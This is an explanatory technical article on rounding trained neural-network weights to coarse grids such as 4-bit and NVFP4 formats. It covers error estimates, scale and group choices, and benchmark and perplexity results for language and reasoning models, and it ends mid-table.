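# Rounding trained neural-network weights to a coarse grid, and why accuracy often survives

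## What does rounding a trained network's weights to a grid involve?

Weight quantisation replaces the numbers stored in a neural network with nearby values from a short list. A network usually comes out of training with 16 or 32 bits for each of these numbers, its weights. After quantisation each weight takes 8 bits, or 4, or sometimes fewer, and 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. The rounded network often performs nearly as well as the original. That is odd on its face, because almost every weight is now slightly wrong and nothing in ordinary training prepared the network for such errors. It is the puzzle that Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) took up in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*

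People round weights mainly to reduce memory traffic, but also to save memory. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) explains that the processor has to read all the weight matrices from memory for each token. When a machine serves few requests at once, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so storing the weights in fewer bytes makes generating text faster and cheaper. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but 18 gigabytes at 4.5 bits, which is the actual storage per weight in one common "4-bit" format.

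### Weights, layers and loss

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W and adds a fixed list b, which gives y = Wx + b. The entries of W are the weights. The numbers passed between layers are the activations, which change with every input while the weights stay fixed. Between matrix products, the network applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

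Training adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to lower the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's predictions are. For a language model the loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token, which Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, write as

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is just e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 8 means roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 8 equally likely tokens. The rise in loss that rounding causes is the rounding damage, and small rises convert easily: 0.02 more loss is about 2% more perplexity.

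Most "4-bit models" store only some of their values in 4 bits. Chen and colleagues, for instance, round only the large weight matrices inside each block of a transformer (the standard language-model architecture), and leave the token embeddings, normalisation layers, output layer and all activations at 16 bits. The large matrices hold most of the weights, so rounding them alone gives most of the saving.

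### The fixed-point grid

The simplest grid is a fixed-point one. Its values are multiples of the grid step Δ = 2^−f, where f is the number of binary digits after the point. With b bits, signed integer codes run from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1, so the range is limited as well as the resolution. To round a weight, we divide it by Δ, take the nearest integer, move that integer to the nearest end of the code range if it falls outside (this is called clipping), and multiply by Δ.

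With b = 4 and f = 3 the step is 1/8, the codes run from −8 to 7, and the grid covers −1 to 0.875. Four weights show what can happen:

| Weight | Weight ÷ Δ | Code | Rounded weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 2.96 | 3 | 0.375 | +0.005 |
| −0.30 | −2.4 | −2 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 1.40 | 11.2 | 7 (clipped) | 0.875 | −0.525 |

The error is at most half a step, here 0.0625, for weights inside the range, but it has no limit for weights outside it. At a given bit width, a larger step widens the range and so reduces clipping, but it also increases the rounding error within the range (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021, *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*). Hardware designers like steps that are powers of two because multiplying by 2^−f only shifts the binary digits. However, Δ can then only double or halve, and the best compromise may lie between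 two allowed values.

The rule in the table, which sends each weight to the closest grid value and never looks at any data, is round-to-nearest.

### How large the errors are

There is a standard estimate, and it takes one line of calculus. Suppose the grid is fine compared with the spread of the weights. Then within a single cell of width Δ the density of weights hardly varies, so a weight that lands in the cell is about equally likely to be anywhere in it. The error e is therefore roughly uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. Its mean is zero, and its variance is

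(1/Δ) ∫ e² de = (1/Δ) · (2/3) · (Δ/2)³ = Δ²/12,

with the integral running from −Δ/2 to Δ/2. A typical error is the square root of that, about 0.29Δ, or 0.036 on the grid in the table. One more bit over the same range halves Δ and so divides the variance by four.

Jokar traces this result to work by Bennett in 1948. Signal engineers have used it since, usually with the further assumption that the errors are uncorrelated with the signal and with each other. *Statistical Theory of Quantization* (Widrow, Kollár and Liu, 1996) surveys the conditions under which the result and this assumption hold. *On the Whiteness of High Resolution Quantization Errors* (2000) shows that the rounding errors of different numbers become uncorrelated as the step shrinks, even if the numbers depend on one another, provided their joint distribution is suitably smooth. The errors need not be independent, which is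 a stronger condition.

Round-to-nearest is deterministic, so rounding the same weight twice gives the same error. The variance Δ²/12 describes the spread of errors across many weights, and treating these errors as random noise is a convenience.

The estimate needs a fine grid and no clipping. The first condition is already doubtful at 4 bits, where Jokar calls the noise model good but says it is exact only as Δ goes to zero. The estimate can fail completely when the grid is too coarse for the weights. For example, rounding weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 to multiples of 1/8 turns nearly every weight into zero, because half a step is 0.0625, more than three standard deviations. The error on each of those weights is minus the weight itself, so the two are perfectly negatively correlated. The formula predicts a typical error of 0.036, nearly twice the typical size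 of the weights.

### Scales and groups

The obvious fix for a grid that does not suit the weights is to stretch or shrink it until it does. Instead of a fixed power of two, let the step be any positive number, the scale, and compute it from the weights. The usual recipe for a signed grid is

Δ = (largest magnitude) / (2^(b−1) − 1),

which puts the largest weight on the outermost grid value, so nothing clips. One scale can serve a whole matrix, or a single row of it, or a group of perhaps 32 or 128 neighbouring weights. Small groups fit better, because an outlier (a weight far larger than those around it) then coarsens the step only for its own group. But every scale takes up storage too. Jokar points out that a separate full-precision scale for each weight would be no compression at all.

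The choice of scale can greatly affect accuracy. Nagel and colleagues rounded the weights of ResNet18, a small image classifier that gets 69.68% of test images right at full precision, to 4 bits. With one scale per matrix, set by the extreme weights, accuracy fell to 0.12%, about the same as guessing among a thousand classes. Choosing the scale to minimise the squared error, which clipped some weights, raised accuracy to 18.82%. Doing this separately for each output channel (in effect, each row of the matrix) raised it to 54.67%. The weights had 4 bits in every case and the activations stayed at full precision, so the differences came entirely from the choice of scales, and the bit width alone is a poor guide to accuracy.

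NVFP4, a format that NVIDIA introduced with its Blackwell processors, takes small groups about as far as anyone does in practice, and it drops the even spacing as well. According to NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*, each block of 16 values shares an 8-bit floating-point scale, and the matrix as a whole has one 32-bit scale on top. Within a block the allowed values, before scaling, are

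0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6.

That makes 15 distinct values, since zero uses up two of the 16 codes. Chen and colleagues spell out the conversion:

1. Divide the largest magnitude in the matrix by 6 × 448 to get the matrix scale. (6 is the top of the list above, and 448 is the largest number the 8-bit scale can hold.)
2. For each block, divide its largest magnitude by 6 times the matrix scale, and round the result to the 8-bit format. This is the block scale.
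3. Divide each weight by both scales and take the nearest allowed value. To recover the weight, multiply back.

If the largest weight in a block is 0.06 and the rounding of the scale itself is ignored, NVFP4 allows the magnitudes 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.015, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06. An evenly spaced grid with integer magnitudes from 0 to 7, as in *MixFP4* (2026), would have a step of about 0.0086. A weight of 0.004 rounds to 0.005 in NVFP4 but to zero on the even grid. A weight of 0.051 rounds to 0.06 in NVFP4, an error of 0.009, but to about 0.0514 on the even grid. NVFP4 is therefore finer near zero, where most weights in a bell-shaped distribution lie, and coarser near the top of the block's range. The variance estimate still applies if Δ is taken as the local spacing and Δ²/12 is averaged over the weights. Which grid works better depends on the block, so *MixFP4* proposes switching between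 the two kinds from block to block.

The scale is chosen to put the largest weight in each block at or near 6, so that weight's error comes mainly from rounding the scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) therefore counts at least one value in sixteen as stored at nearly 8-bit precision. An NVFP4 block takes 72 bits, with 16 × 4 for the values and 8 for the scale, or 4.5 bits per weight (*SharQ*, 2026). The older MXFP4 format uses the same unevenly spaced values but shares each scale among 32 weights and allows only powers of two as scales, which comes to 4.25 bits per weight. NVFP4 uses a quarter of a bit more per weight, but *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026) reports that it gives lower error and keeps more accuracy in practice.

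Because so many grids are in use, relative weight error is a better way to compare them than step size alone. It is the square root of the summed squared errors in a matrix, divided by the square root of the summed squared weights. For NVFP4 with round-to-nearest, Chen and colleagues measured a relative weight error of about 9.5% in each of six language models, which ranged from 1.4 billion to 32 billion weights. Errors nearly a tenth the size of the weights are not negligible, so the networks' tolerance of them needs an explanation.

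### Rounding after training or during it

The process described so far is post-training quantisation, which rounds a finished network's weights without retraining. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, moves each weight to the nearest grid point. Other methods choose the rounding using calibration data, a small set of sample inputs. GPTQ, for example, rounds the weights in turn and adjusts those not yet rounded to offset the error.

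In quantisation-aware training, the training program simulates the rounding while it is still adjusting the weights, so it minimises the loss of the rounded network. Nagel and colleagues find that this generally gets closer to full-precision accuracy at low bit widths than rounding after training does, but it takes more work and requires access to training data. Good accuracy is to be expected when training has already fitted the weights to the grid, so it is weak evidence about why a network trained without any rounding stays accurate when rounded.

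### Coarse compared with what?

Whether a step of 1/8 is coarse depends on the size of the weights, which is partly arbitrary in many networks.

Rounding to the same grid can affect two networks differently even when they compute the same function. Suppose two consecutive layers have a ReLU between them. Because ReLU(sx) = s·ReLU(x) for any positive s, multiplying the earlier layer's weights and its added list b by 10 makes the activations between the layers ten times larger. Dividing the later layer's weights by 10 cancels this, so every output stays the same. Now suppose the path through one neuron has a weight of 0.05 going in and a weight of 5 coming out, so that a positive input x contributes 0.05 × 5 × x = 0.25x. On the 4-bit grid with Δ = 1/8, rounding turns 0.05 into 0 and clips 5 to 0.875, so the path contributes nothing. After the rescaling, both weights are 0.5, which is on the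 grid, so the rounded path still computes exactly 0.25x.

Computing the scale from the weights removes this particular problem. Multiplying a whole matrix by 10 then multiplies its step by 10 as well, so the relative weight error stays the same. But a single scale per matrix can't correct for imbalance inside the matrix, where some channels have much larger weights than others. Two 2019 papers, *Same, Same But Different* and *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, use the same rescaling to correct this imbalance, with a separate factor for each channel. In the second paper, by Nagel and colleagues, the factor makes the channel's range in the earlier layer equal to its range in the later one, as the factor of 10 did for 0.05 and 5.

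MobileNetV2, an image classifier whose weight ranges differ widely between channels, scored 71.72% at full precision and 0.12% after its weights and activations were converted to 8 bits. Rescaling the channels before rounding barely changed the full-precision score, at 71.70%, but raised the 8-bit score to 69.91%. Giving each channel its own rounding scale, without rescaling the channels first, did about as well, at 70.65%.

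## How coarse can the grid be before performance falls?

### Early history

Engineers knew long before large language models that a trained network can run on coarse numbers. In the early 1990s, chip designers wanted to know how few bits neural-network hardware needed. Holt and Hwang (1993), in *Finite Precision Error Analysis of Neural Network Hardware Implementations*, estimated that a small network needs roughly 8 bits to run once trained and roughly twice that to train. Training needs more because it makes many tiny changes to each weight, and rounding erases any change smaller than half a grid step.

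Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao (2011), in *Improving the Speed of Neural Networks on CPUs*, ran a speech recogniser in 8-bit arithmetic on ordinary processors without losing accuracy. Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision*, trained image classifiers with 16-bit fixed-point numbers. They rounded up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, which preserved small weight updates on average. For networks trained without rounding, the interesting range today is below 8 bits.

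### Four bits

Qwen3-32B is an open language model from Alibaba. Chen and colleagues rounded the large matrices in its blocks to NVFP4, using round-to-nearest and no calibration data. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks fell by 0.43 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Subject | 16 bits | NVFP4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 61.09% | 61.26% | +0.17 |
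| ARC-Easy | easier school science | 83.42% | 83.33% | −0.09 |
| HellaSwag | likely continuation of a scene | 82.66% | 82.45% | −0.21 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 80.77% | 80.34% | −0.43 |
| WinoGrande | which of two nouns fits a gap | 72.85% | 70.48% | −2.37 |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 38.80% | 39.17% | +0.37 |

WinoGrande accounts for nearly all of the loss. The other five benchmarks lost 0.04 points on average, and two of them improved. Even the WinoGrande drop is slightly less than twice the standard deviation of either score (about 1.3 points), so chance may explain part of it. Both versions answered the same questions, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than those deviations suggest. Still, benchmarks of this size can barely detect a loss this small.

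The loss is a more sensitive measure, because every token contributes to it. Chen and colleagues ran both versions on 64 passages from each of three text collections, with 512 predictions per passage, or about 33,000 per collection. The loss rose by 0.019 on C4 (web pages), 0.034 on WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and 0.040 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems with worked solutions). Perplexity rose by about 2%, 3.5% and 4%, respectively. On GSM8K the model only predicted the next token of solutions that people had written, so the 0.040 rise does not measure how many problems it could still solve.

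### The shape of the damage curve

Urdshals and colleagues measured how loss changes as the grid gets coarser in Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on the same data in the same order. The models they tested had between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used an evenly spaced grid, symmetric about zero, and varied the number of allowed values. For each number of values, they searched for the clipping point that gave the lowest loss, so their results show the damage that remains after tuning the grid's range.

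On a fine grid, the loss stays close to its original value. As the grid gets coarser, the loss climbs, and it climbs steeply once it has risen by about 0.5. Urdshals and colleagues used this point, the knee of the curve, as the cut-off for their measure of how compressible each model is. The knee is a poor guide to choosing a grid for deployment, because much of the useful performance is lost before the loss reaches it. A rise of 0.5 multiplies perplexity by 1.65 and is more than twelve times the largest rise that Chen and colleagues measured for NVFP4.

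Arithmetic partly explains why performance seems to fall suddenly as the grid gets coarser. Removing one bit roughly quadruples the variance of the rounding errors. If the increase in loss is proportional to that variance, an increase of 0.001 at 8 bits becomes 0.004 at 7 bits, 0.016 at 6, 0.064 at 5, 0.26 at 4 and about 1 at 3. On a plot with a linear vertical axis, this curve looks flat and then suddenly steep, even though the increase quadruples with each bit removed.

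Real figures follow this pattern at first, then depart from it. In *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) rounded Qwen3 models to between 2 and 8 bits. Besides round-to-nearest, they used AWQ, a method that uses calibration data to find the most important weight channels and rescales them before rounding to reduce their rounding error. The table shows results for the 8-billion-weight base model, with one scale for each output channel. The loss rise is calculated from the perplexities.

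| Bits | Perplexity, round-to-nearest | Perplexity, AWQ | Loss rise, AWQ | MMLU, AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (unrounded) | 6.99 | 6.99 | – | 76.7% |
| 8 | 7.00 | 6.99 | 0.00 | 76.6% |
| 4 | 9.90 | 7.73 | 0.10 | 73.8% |
| 3 | – | 11.4 | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| 2 | 9.3 million | 13.4 million | 14.5 | 24.8% |

At 8 bits the rounded model is practically identical to the original, and the same was true of the other base models in the study, which had 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Under AWQ, the damage grows about fivefold from 4 bits to 3. This is close to the increase in the variance of the rounding error, since a 4-bit range has 15 steps, a 3-bit range has 7, and (15/7)² is 4.6. The variance should grow by another factor of about five from 3 bits to 2, but the damage grows thirtyfold. The increase from 4 bits to 3 may therefore be mostly due to the larger steps, while the collapse at 2 bits is a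 real change in the model's behaviour.

The 2-bit model's MMLU score of 24.8% is about what guessing would give, since each question has four possible answers. Qwen3 chooses among roughly 150,000 tokens, so a model that gave each token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 150,000. The 2-bit model's perplexity is far higher, which means it gives the correct token much less probability than a blind guess would.

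In the 4-bit row, with round-to-nearest and one scale per channel, the loss rose by 0.35, about ten times the rise that Chen and colleagues found with NVFP4 on Wikipedia text. The scales probably explain part of the gap, since each one here covers the thousands of weights in a channel, compared with 16 in NVFP4. The two tests also used different models and slightly different text, so the gap can't be attributed to the scales alone.

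### Three bits and below

The accuracy lost at 3 bits depends heavily on the model, the scales and the test. *LiftQuant* (2026) reports averages over five multiple-choice benchmarks of science and everyday reasoning. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, fell from 68.58% to 67.30% with the 3-bit method the paper calls LiftUQ, and to 66.32% with a rival method. The 70-billion-weight Llama-3 fell from 75.33% to 73.65% with AWQ and a scale for every 128 weights. These losses of about one or two points are much smaller than the 19 points that Qwen3-8B lost on MMLU.

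Part of that gap comes from the choice of test. The same 3-bit Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on MMLU but 10.5 on six easier benchmarks, falling from 71.3% to 60.8%. Many of these benchmarks only require picking the most likely of a few candidate sentences, which a damaged model can often still do. A 3-bit result on such tests alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its abilities.

At 2 bits, ordinary methods fail even with calibration data. GPTQ reduced the perplexity of Qwen3-8B from 9.3 million to 4,750, but the model was still of no practical use because its MMLU score stayed at chance. *Revisiting Adaptive Rounding with Vectorized Reparameterization for LLM Quantization* (2026) also found that GPTQ collapses at 2 bits. The paper's method, which learns which way to round each weight, kept perplexity below 100, but this is still severe damage because the Llama-family models it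 tested have single-digit perplexities before rounding.

Performance collapses when weights are rounded to one bit each. In *All for 1-Bit* (2026), round-to-nearest at 1 bit cut a language model's average over seven benchmarks from 72.51% to 25.82%, and the remaining score is all guesswork. The model scored about 52% on the two benchmarks with two options per question, and zero on LAMBADA, where it has to produce the missing last word of a passage. Guessing scores well above zero on multiple-choice tests, so averages over them make ruined models look better than they are.

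These failures occurred when weights were rounded without retraining, so they don't show that 2 or 3 bits are too few for a working network. In *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) gave finished models a short round of quantisation-aware training, which taught them to match the output probabilities of an unrounded model. This took about 100 million tokens, compared with 1.7 trillion for the main training of their smaller models. They tested instruction-tuned models on grids from 6 bits down to 2, and the final recipe kept between 90% and 104% of the original few-shot accuracy (accuracy when the prompt includes a few solved examples). They released versions only down to 3 bits.

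### Changed answers behind equal accuracy

A model can keep its score after rounding and still give different answers. In the Qwen3-32B test, Chen and colleagues gave the original and the NVFP4 version the same preceding text and compared their most probable next tokens. These differed at 10.7% of positions on C4, 12.7% on WikiText-103 and 8.3% on GSM8K. About 85% of the original's ten highest-ranked tokens stayed in the top ten.

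A changed first choice at one position in ten seems hard to square with a loss that rose by 2 to 4 hundredths. The explanation is that most changes happen where the choice was close. Before a language model assigns probabilities it gives each token a score z, and rounding shifts each score by some amount Δz. The top token a keeps its place exactly when

zₐ − zⱼ > Δzⱼ − Δzₐ for every other token j.

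A small shift in probabilities won't change the top token if it leads by a wide margin, but it can swap two tokens with probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30. That swap counts as a full change of the top choice, yet it changes the loss at that position by only about 0.03, and half the time the loss falls.

Benchmark accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. Suppose a rounded model, tested on 1,000 questions, gets 30 wrong that the original got right and 26 right that the original got wrong. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, about what Chen and colleagues measured, but 56 answers have changed between right and wrong. These changes matter to someone who tested the original carefully and wants to rely on those tests after rounding, though not to someone who only needs a model of a certain quality.

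Changed tokens also matter more when the model writes its own text, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. At one change per 8 to 12 positions, two versions that always write their top choice would diverge within about a dozen tokens. They probably match for longer than that, since these rates were measured on text written by people, and a model's own text tends to have fewer positions where the top two tokens are almost equally likely. But over a long answer the versions will almost certainly diverge. Next-token measurements can't show whether the new text is worse or only different.

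### Long reasoning

Reasoning models are a natural test because they write thousands of tokens of working before answering. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested such models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Most were smaller models trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a large model. The five benchmarks covered school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500), competition problems (AIME-120), graduate-level science and programming. The weight-only tests used GPTQ and AWQ, with one scale for every 128 weights.

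At 4 bits, the better of the two methods lowered the average score of the 1.5-billion-weight model by 1.36 points and that of the 32-billion-weight model by 0.82. At 3 bits, the losses were over 10 points for the smaller model and about 3 for the larger. Losses were larger on harder tasks. With 3-bit AWQ, the 7-billion-weight model lost about 2 points on GSM8K but 15 on AIME-120. AIME-120 has only 120 problems, so a single score has a standard error of around 4.5 points. Chance could easily explain a small drop on it, but is a less likely explanation for a drop of 15.

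Coarse rounding can be worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that a 32-billion-weight model at 3 bits scored about 17 points higher on the programming benchmark than a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits. The two models take up about the same amount of memory, roughly 14.5 gigabytes.

They also checked whether rounded models write longer answers. The length hardly changed at 4 bits but grew at 3 bits, most of all in the smallest model. When they forced the models to reason for longer, accuracy generally improved, but less in the rounded models than in the originals.

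Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, looked into this lengthening with five models and a similar set of benchmarks. The averages for 3-bit AWQ are:

| Model | Accuracy, 16 bits | Accuracy, 3 bits | Tokens, 16 bits | Tokens, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.5% | 29.0% | 11,200 | 28,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.5% | 57.3% | 9,000 | 11,000 |
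| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.3% | 46.8% | 9,600 | 10,100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.7% | 66.7% | 8,500 | 9,700 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0% | 72.9% | 9,900 | 10,500 |

The smallest model had the most extreme result. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average output grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. With GPTQ at the same bit width, it scored 71.6% and averaged 6,800 tokens.

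Lotfi and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by cause. They labelled some by hand and used GPT-5 for the rest, after adjusting its instructions until it agreed with the human labels more than 95% of the time. The unrounded model made 72 errors on the 500 problems. In 19 of them, it reached the correct answer in its working but did not give it as its final answer, usually because it reopened the question or started on another approach. The 3-bit AWQ version made 265 errors, including 139 of this kind. Abandoned correct answers therefore account for 120 of the 193 additional errors. The other 73 are ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong plan or an arithmetic slip.

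The reason seems to be the same one that lets a model keep its accuracy while its top tokens change. Lotfi and colleagues gave the original model and the 3-bit version the same text and measured how much their predicted probabilities differed at each position. The difference tended to be larger where the original spread its probability over more tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" had some of the largest differences, and mathematical symbols had some of the smallest. Rounding therefore disturbs the calculation less than the decision to continue or backtrack, and a long solution contains many such decisions.

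To test this, they subtracted a fixed penalty from the scores of 50 hesitation words each time the model chose its next token. Accuracy of the 3-bit model on MATH-500 rose from 47.0% to 61.2%, and the average output shrank from 23,400 tokens to 12,900. Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect. This is good evidence that needless detours cause some of the errors. However, they report results for the best penalty strength in each case, which slightly overstates the benefit, and even then the penalty recovered only 14 of the 39 lost points.

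The explanation also fits the smallest model much better than the others. Llama-8B lost 14.5 points on average at 3 bits, yet its outputs grew by only 5%. On the competition problems, its accuracy fell from 44.4% to 12.2% with almost no change in length. Longer outputs were therefore not the main cause of its losses.

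## What keeps the rounding error of one layer small?

Rounding weights to 4 bits leaves errors about a tenth the size of the weights. A neuron adds up thousands of these errors, so how they combine determines whether its output stays usable.

A neuron computes one entry of the product Wx, which is y = Σ wᵢxᵢ over its n inputs. If rounding changes each weight wᵢ by δᵢ, the output changes by

Σ δᵢxᵢ.

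Suppose the errors have mean zero and variance Δ²/12, as on a fine grid, and are independent of each other and of the input. Their variances then add, each multiplied by the square of its input:

variance of the output error = (Δ²/12) Σ xᵢ² = (Δ²/12)‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. The largest possible error is much bigger. It occurs when every weight lies halfway between two grid values and rounds in the direction that matches the sign of its input, so that nothing cancels. The error is then (Δ/2) Σ|xᵢ|, usually written (Δ/2)‖x‖₁.

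With 4,096 inputs of +1 or −1, ‖x‖ is 64, so the typical error is 64 × 0.289Δ, or about 18.5Δ. The worst case is 2,048Δ, which is 111 times larger. The chance that the error exceeds even a tenth of the worst case is below three in a billion, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent errors of limited size. Round-to-nearest uses no data, so it doesn't choose the signs of the errors to match those of a particular input.

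### Do errors average out in wide layers?

Rounding errors partly cancel when a layer sums its inputs, so the total error grows roughly as √n with the number of inputs n, more slowly than in the worst case. This cancellation is a common explanation for why wide layers tolerate rounding, but width helps only if the signal grows faster than √n.

Often it doesn't. If the weights have standard deviation σ and look random relative to the input, positive and negative products mostly cancel in the signal too, and a typical output has size σ‖x‖. The ratio of error to signal is

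(Δ/√12)‖x‖ / (σ‖x‖) = Δ/(σ√12).

A neuron's typical relative output error is about the same as its relative weight error, whether it has 16 inputs or 16,384. Chen, Beyer and colleagues measured a relative weight error of 9.5% for NVFP4, so a typical output would be off by about 9.5%.

Width does help where the weights line up with the input. Let r be the relative weight error and c the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the input vector. The signal is then c‖w‖‖x‖ and the typical error is r‖w‖‖x‖/√n, so the ratio is

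r / (c√n).

For unrelated vectors, c is about 1/√n, which gives r again. If c is 0.1 and there are 4,096 inputs, the ratio is 6.4 times smaller, falling from 9.5% to 1.5%. So a neuron's relative error is smaller when it responds strongly because the input matches its weights than when it responds weakly because the products nearly cancel.

Urban (2026), in *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?*, rounded a small image classifier to 4 bits and measured each layer's error separately, giving each one exact inputs. The relative weight error was about 13%. The output errors, converted from decibels, ranged from 12% to 21% of the signal. The layer with the most inputs per neuron (288) had an output error of 14%, and the one with the fewest (27) had 12%. Five layers are a small sample, but they show no benefit from having more inputs per neuron.

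### Guaranteed bounds and observed errors

Some applications need a bound on the rounding error that holds for every possible input. Šíma and Vidnerová (2025), in *Weight-Rounding Error in Deep Neural Networks*, derived such bounds for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, layers of 2,000 and 1,000 neurons, and 10 outputs. They reduced its weights from 32 bits to 16 and calculated an interval for each neuron that is guaranteed to contain its error. The widest intervals were about ±0.016 in the first layer, ±2.7 in the second and ±85 in the third.

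The observed error, summed over all ten outputs, never exceeded 0.033 on any of 70,000 images. The guaranteed limit on the same sum is above 580, more than 17,000 times as large. The limit is so loose because it is calculated as if every neuron's inputs took their worst values at once, which usually no single image can cause. Finding the true maximum is NP-hard even for two layers, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

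Šíma and Vidnerová therefore searched for inputs that produce large errors. A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as the same neurons stay active, so linear programming can find the largest error within such a region. The largest error was 0.033 on the images themselves and 0.099 in the regions around them, still far below the guaranteed limit. Worse inputs may exist outside these regions.

They repeated the measurement with fewer bits, on a sample of 10,000 images:

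| Bits | Accuracy | Average error | Largest error | Largest error found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.30% | 0.0076 | 0.025 | 0.093 |
| 12 | 98.30% | 0.14 | 0.61 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 98.30% | 2.1 | 8.2 | 17.6 |
| 6 | 98.30% | 10.2 | 40.4 | 85.6 |
| 4 | 24.85% | 81 | 301 | 479 |

Removing four bits makes the step 16 times larger. The average error grew roughly in proportion, 18-fold from 16 bits to 12 and 16-fold from 12 to 8. Accuracy stayed the same down to 6 bits, presumably because the correct digit's score usually exceeded the others by more than the error. From 6 bits to 4, the error grew eightfold, twice as much as the step, and accuracy collapsed. A convolutional network trained on the same digits had an average error of only 7.7 at 4 bits and kept 99.14% accuracy.

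### How one outlier spoils a grid

The relative error depends on the ratio of the grid step Δ to the weights' standard deviation σ. If the weights follow a bell curve and integer codes from −7 to 7 cover ±4σ, the step is 4σ/7, or 0.57σ, and the relative error is 0.57/√12, or 0.165. A single large weight can greatly increase the ratio for all the weights that share its scale.

If one weight of 20σ is added, the step has to grow to 20σ/7, or 2.86σ, to include it. About 85% of the weights are smaller than half a step, 1.43σ, and become zero. The relative error of the ordinary weights rises to about 0.78. They now use only three of the fifteen grid values, and the other twelve only extend the grid to reach the large weight.

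Jokar calls the ratio of the largest magnitude to the typical one the crest factor. Without clipping, the relative error is approximately

crest factor / ((2^(b−1) − 1)√12).

Doubling the crest factor doubles the error, which is equivalent to losing about 0.8 of a bit at 4 bits and close to a full bit at higher widths. Outliers that spoil a 4-bit grid do little harm at 8 bits because the largest code is 127, so an outlier of 20σ leaves a relative error of only 4.5%.

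Activations have outliers too. These don't stretch the grid for the weights, but they amplify the rounding errors of the weights they multiply (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Astro*). Suppose 127 inputs have size 1 and one has size 30. The large input then contributes 900 of the 1,027 in ‖x‖². The rounding error of the one weight it multiplies causes 88% of the variance of the output error, so the errors hardly average out. The damage is worst when a large weight coarsens the grid in a group that also receives large inputs. Before rounding, the *Astro* method adjusts the weights to remove large values from such groups while keeping the layer's output nearly the same.

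### Smaller groups and clipping

The simplest remedy is to let fewer weights share a scale. When a row of 4,096 weights shares one scale, the 20σ outlier causes about 3,500 others to round to zero. If each group of 16 weights has its own scale, the outlier can affect only the other 15 in its group.

Small groups reduce the error even without outliers, because the largest magnitude in a sample from a bell curve is usually smaller when the sample is small. It is typically about 3.8σ among 4,096 weights, 2.8σ among 128 and 2.0σ among 16. On the grid from −7 to 7, the relative error falls from roughly 0.155 for groups of 4,096 to 0.115 for groups of 128 and 0.084 for groups of 16. But storing a 16-bit scale for each group adds an eighth of a bit per weight in groups of 128 and a whole bit in groups of 16.

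Amboage, Monteagudo-Lago and colleagues measured the effect of sharing each scale among fewer weights in Llama-3.2-3B (*Optimal Post-Training Quantization Scales and Where to Find Them*, 2026). The model's perplexity was 7.14 before rounding. After 4-bit round-to-nearest, it was 9.61 with one scale per output channel, 7.72 with one per group of 32 weights, and 7.69 with one per group of 16. Groups of 32 were therefore enough to get most of the improvement.

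Clipping the outlier from 20σ to 4σ restores the finer grid step of 0.57σ but leaves an error of 16σ on that weight. In units of σ², this adds 256 to the total squared error and removes about 0.58 for each ordinary weight. Clipping to 4σ therefore lowers the total error only if the outlier shares its scale with more than about 440 other weights, though a milder clip can lower it in smaller groups.

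This calculation treats all weight errors as equally harmful, which can be disastrously wrong. Amboage and colleagues compared three rules for choosing one scale per channel, again with 4-bit round-to-nearest. The perplexities for three Llama-3 models are:

| Rule for the scale | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 8.97 | 7.14 | 5.89 |
| Fit the largest weight | 22.3 | 9.61 | 7.83 |
| Minimise squared weight error | 136 | about 8,000 | about 90,000 |
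| Minimise output error on calibration data | 11.0 | 7.92 | 6.64 |

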